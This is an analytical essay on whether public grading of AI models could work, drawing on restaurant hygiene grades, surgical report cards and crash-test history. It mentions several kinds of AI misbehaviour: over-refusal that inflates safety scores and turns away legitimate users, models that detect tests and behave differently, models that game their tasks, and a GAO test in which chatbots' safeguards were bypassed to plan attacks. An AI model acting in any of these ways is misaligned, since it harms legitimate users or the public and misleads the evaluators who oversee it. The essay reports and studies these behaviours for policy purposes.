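On the day the Belfer study came out, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, released the results of a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators had randomly assigned two chatbots to a bomb scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, although investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience.

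All four companies replied in writing. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI said it had strengthened its safety measures since the tests, and that Anthropic described additional protections. Google pointed out that the tests involved earlier models. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer alternatives.

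How these replies are judged depends heavily on the Belfer standard's requirement that a company credit the finding. A general statement that safeguards are stronger would not meet it. OpenAI's retest is more informative, but OpenAI ran it itself and had not developed Astra in response to the GAO. The GAO had trouble interpreting even what it saw directly. Two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

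Customers could not act on the report either, because it does not identify which chatbot gave each answer. Anthropic said the GAO had run too few trials to compare the four chatbots, and the GAO agreed. Keeping the prompts secret was sensible, since they would help attackers. But because the results were anonymous and the scenarios differed, no company could gain customers by doing better. The main pressure will probably come from Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans an early hearing on AI risks.

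### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade in the window. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the scores at the restaurants. The rule took effect in January 1998, though each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether and when to adopt it.

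Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie used this change to test whether disclosure improves quality. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined inspection records with confidential tax data for 13,544 restaurants and with hospital admissions across California. They reported three main effects:

- The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%.
- Customers began to respond to hygiene. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B.
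- Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

The effect on hospital admissions mattered most, partly because the policy was meant to prevent illness. It was also better evidence than the scores, which could have risen because inspectors became more generous, whereas if fewer people fell ill, the kitchens must have become cleaner.

To isolate the effect on illness, Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illness with other digestive disorders. The comparison resembles a method that economists call triple differences. For each kind of illness, it starts with the change in Los Angeles minus the change elsewhere:

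Relative change = (LA after − LA before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

The estimated effect of the cards is the relative change for food-related illness minus the relative change for other digestive disorders. The calculation uses logarithms, so the differences correspond to percentages. If food-related admissions fell by 25% in Los Angeles and 5% elsewhere, while other digestive admissions did not change in either place, the estimated effect of the cards would be a fall of roughly 20%.

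This works only if food-related illness in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the same trend as elsewhere. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that it would not have. They extended the hospital data from five years to 1983–2009, which revealed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California and peaked in 1994, just before the original data began. Illness was therefore already falling in Los Angeles when the grade cards were introduced, and the north of the state had not had the outbreak.

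They also ran a placebo test, applying the same analysis to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its rules on grading. If the method were sound, it should have found no effect there. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, published figures that make the comparison easy:

| Analysis | Estimated change in Los Angeles with mandatory cards | Estimated change in the rest of Southern California in 1999, without cards |
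|---|---|---|
| Jin and Leslie's original model | −27% | −27% |
| The same model with a missing term added | −18% | −19% |

The percentages are converted from logarithms, and the first is larger than Jin and Leslie's 20% because the data differ slightly. The missing term allows food-related illness and other digestive disorders to follow different trends across the state. Jin and Leslie now accept that including it makes the results more trustworthy.

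In their reply to the critique, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They agreed that there was no significant difference from the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene there too, for example if restaurant chains raised their standards across the region. Comparing Los Angeles with neighbouring counties would then hide a real benefit.

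Handan-Nader and Ho give good reasons to doubt this explanation. Illness had been falling across Southern California since 1994. Investigators had traced much of the outbreak to a single large egg ranch, and the state then tightened safety rules for egg producers. The model's estimated effect of the cards also appears at full size in the first quarter of 1998. By Jin and Leslie's own figures, most restaurants had no card for most of that quarter because inspectors had not yet visited them. The outbreak is a much more likely cause of the fall than the cards.

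The cards may still have affected health. When Ho and colleagues planned a randomized trial of grading in Seattle, they found that food-related admissions fluctuate so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect.

They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the revenue finding is the best remaining evidence that disclosure changed behaviour. The rise in scores is harder to interpret without the evidence from hospitals, because inspectors may have become more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence of leniency increasing over time, as well as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

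Policymakers had relied heavily on the disputed result. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after 2003, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Yet for 16 years nobody had checked the finding against a longer record.

Newer evidence from New York City gives some support for restaurant grading. Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg compared the city with the rest of the state before and after the city introduced grades. Salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state from 2011 to 2015, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). Again, other changes in the city during those years could have contributed.

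Ratings in other fields have mostly had modest effects. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that report cards for nursing homes made patients only slightly more likely to choose better-rated homes. Grades given to schools affected nearby house prices at first, but the effect faded because the grades varied so much by chance.

### Hospitals that avoided sicker patients

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. Deaths after surgery fell substantially in New York, but *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) questions whether publication was the main cause. Deaths also fell in northern New England, where hospitals worked on quality confidentially, and in Massachusetts, which had no public report cards at the time.

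A hospital can lower its death rate by operating better or by choosing healthier patients. Suppose it operates on 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 10 very sick ones, each with a 20% risk. Its expected death rate is 3.8%. If it turns the 10 sick patients away, the expected rate falls to 2%, although its surgeons are no better and the sickest patients may get no operation.

States try to prevent this by adjusting the figures for each patient's recorded risks. But surgeons see signs of frailty that the records leave out, so they can still gain by avoiding certain patients. In a 2003 study of elderly heart patients, David Dranove and three other economists concluded that report cards had helped match patients with suitable hospitals but had also led hospitals to avoid sicker patients. They found that, on balance, costs rose and health got worse, at least in the short run,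 particularly for sicker patients.

Over-refusal is a close parallel in foundation models, since a developer can raise a model's safety score by making it refuse anything that sounds risky. A nurse with a legitimate question about a lethal dose would then be turned away, like the patient at the hospital. The XSTest part of HELM Safety penalizes such refusals, but heart surgery report cards had no similar penalty for refusing to operate.

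### Crash tests and emissions software

Car crash tests are a more encouraging precedent because regulators checked whether the scores predicted driver deaths. The US government has published results for new cars since 1979. In 1994 it compared them with real head-on collisions between cars of equal weight and found that drivers of cars with good scores were 20% to 25% less likely to die than drivers of cars with poor scores. Few safety benchmarks for language models have been checked against real outcomes in a comparable way.

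Manufacturers still designed cars for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, began testing crashes that hit only the front corner on the driver's side. Four years later, it tested the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one did equally well. The test had improved protection for drivers, but the improvement did not extend to front-seat passengers. The institute then started rating the passenger side as well.

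Volkswagen went much further by installing software in about 11 million diesel cars that could detect an official emissions test from signs such as the movement of the steering wheel. The software turned the emissions controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road. A language model can also detect a test and behave differently, though its developer may not have intended this.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, gave US regulators evidence, but Volkswagen admitted what it had done only in September 2015, because the regulators had threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

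### Which conditions hold for foundation models

People saw the Los Angeles restaurant grade while choosing where to eat, and it needed no explanation. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies from A+ to F on six subjects, such as current harms and safety frameworks. Its grades are easy to read, but they do not rate individual models, and users do not see them when they open a chatbot.

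A single letter grade would also hide differences that matter to users. The testing company Gray Swan tracks 17 risks separately. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in other material, with a 2.3% failure rate. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had one of the highest rates of gaming its tasks, at 62.8%. A bank that lets a model read customers' emails would care most about the first test, and a software company might care more about the second.

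Leslie doubted that grades would work as well for health plans. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that some people want the cheapest plan and others want the best care at any price, so one grade would not mean the same thing to everyone. He also expected insurers to pursue the grade even where its criteria did not suit them. Both concerns apply to foundation models, which have far more uses than a health plan.

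Switching models is easy for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters but harder for a company that has built a product on one model, because the company has to rewrite its prompts and test everything again. But companies have more to lose from a bad model and can afford staff who read evaluation reports. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers that sell mainly to businesses disclosed more than the others, which suggests that business customers already have some influence.

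The greatest difference between restaurant grades and model evaluations is who gets hurt. Diners who pick a dirty restaurant risk their own health, so they have good reason to check the grade. The victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon usually had no say in which model the attacker used, and some customers may even prefer a model that refuses less. Customer pressure is therefore likely to reduce wrong answers, leaks of private data and other faults that harm customers themselves. Preventing large-scale misuse requires someone to act on the public's behalf, and the Belfer researchers found only one case of binding action.

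Unlike restaurants, AI developers also often choose or pay their own inspectors. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matches 519 evaluations in 75 system cards with the organisations that ran and funded them. It reports that developers ran 68% themselves and also funded some of the outside evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that companies largely control what evaluators assess and what the public sees, because they hold the necessary data and access. Even OpenAI's new outside assessors often cannot choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

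In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter setting minimum conditions for embedding evaluators in companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. Under these conditions, a company could still pay an evaluator an ordinary fee and decide whether to hire it again.

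In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose to break that link by having AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Contributing 0.05% of its capital spending on AI would cost each of the largest developers about $10 million to $50 million. Assessors who work with only one company would also have to rotate after a set period, as is common among Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect cars and other machinery. The plan would remove an assessor's fear of losing a particular client. But an industry body would start the fund, and if contributions were voluntary, companies could threaten to leave after a run of bad results. A legal duty to pay would make the fund much more independent.

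Some restaurant inspectors became lenient or inconsistent even though they were independent, so independent model evaluators need to be checked too. One way is to have two evaluators test the same model separately and publish how much their results differ.

Los Angeles inspectors came back about twice a year, usually at random times, so a restaurant could earn a better grade or lose a good one. Evaluations of foundation models rarely have this kind of follow-up, and a model may be obsolete by the time a report on it appears. The GAO could repeat its covert tests on the chatbots' current versions to see whether the new safeguards work. If it ran both scenarios on all four chatbots, with enough trials of each, it could also name the chatbots in its results, which would give customers a reason to switch.
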